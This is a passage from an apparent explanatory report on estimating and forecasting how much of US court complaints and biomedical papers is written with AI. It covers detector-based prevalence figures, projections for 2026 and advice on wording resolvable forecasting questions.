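New rules could make the share drop suddenly. Strom describes a bill in New York that would ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the tools' owners. An insurer has already sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, which the company denies. If chatbots began refusing to draft complaints, use could fall within months, although people might switch to models they run on their own computers. If a court required everyone to use its own complaint form, detectors would have less free text to examine.

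The researchers behind these studies mostly predict the direction of change. Shah and Levy describe a growing backlog of cases against federal agencies, whose own costs of responding have not fallen, and an arms race between litigants. Kusumegi and colleagues expect newer models to affect science far more than the ones they studied. Nobody could score these predictions as right or wrong, because they give no share and no date.

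### Projecting how much of a paper a model writes

The share of biomedical papers with any AI assistance is close to its limit. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate it at 89% in December 2025. If the log-odds rise by as much over the following year as they did in the last full year, the share would reach about 96%. Most of the remaining growth would have to come from places such as the UK, where many authors still seem to write without a language model.

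The share for passages has more room to rise. Signs of a language model appeared in 21% of random 255-word passages from the main text in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 40% in December 2025. Repeating the increase from 2024 to 2025 gives about 59% for December 2026. The slower pace of late 2025 gives about 49%, but that pace is uncertain because the December figure has a standard error of three percentage points.

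Even the share of passages with signs of AI is only a rough guide to how much models write. A passage counts the same whether a model changed one sentence or wrote all of it, and marker words become less common as models change. If authors move from polishing with models to drafting with them, that share could stay at 50% while the share of sentences written by a model doubles. Forecasts about science should therefore estimate the share of sentences or words, with separate figures for reworded and drafted text.

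### How to word a forecasting question

A forecasting question is only useful if two people who disagree about the future would agree afterwards on who was right. "Will AI write most scientific papers by 2028?" doesn't meet that standard. Someone could answer yes because most biomedical papers already show signs of AI, or no because models write few papers from start to finish.

A better question for the courts would be: "If researchers draw 1,000 complaints at random from all non-prisoner civil cases filed in US district courts in 2027, and run Pangram 4 on the full text of each by July 1, 2028, what percentage will receive a score above zero?" This wording fixes the population, period, unit, program and threshold. The question needs to include the settings because they can greatly change the flagged share, as Stanford HAI reports.

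The question should also specify who will do the scan and what happens if they can't. If the company withdraws Pangram 4, for instance, the researchers could use the newest version, provided they rescan the complaints from earlier years and publish both results. If nobody does the scan by the deadline, the question should be void, because a missing result is not evidence of low use.

The sample has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. With a result near 35%, the margin of error is about three percentage points for 1,000 complaints and seven for 200. If the true share were 34%, a bet on whether the measured share will exceed 35% would be decided largely by chance, so it is better to ask forecasters for a percentage and score them by how close they come. At the price PACER will charge from January 2027, 1,000 complaints of 25 pages each would cost about $3,000.

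A second question should cover the corrected prevalence, because a change in models alone could lower the flagged share. It should specify which models the researchers will use to test sensitivity and what mix of polishing and drafting they will assume. For scientific papers, it should also specify the archive, whether papers are dated by their first posting or latest version, and, if the method counts words, the word list and baseline years. The researchers should run the same calculation on neutral words and agree beforehand how large a false reading would void the result.
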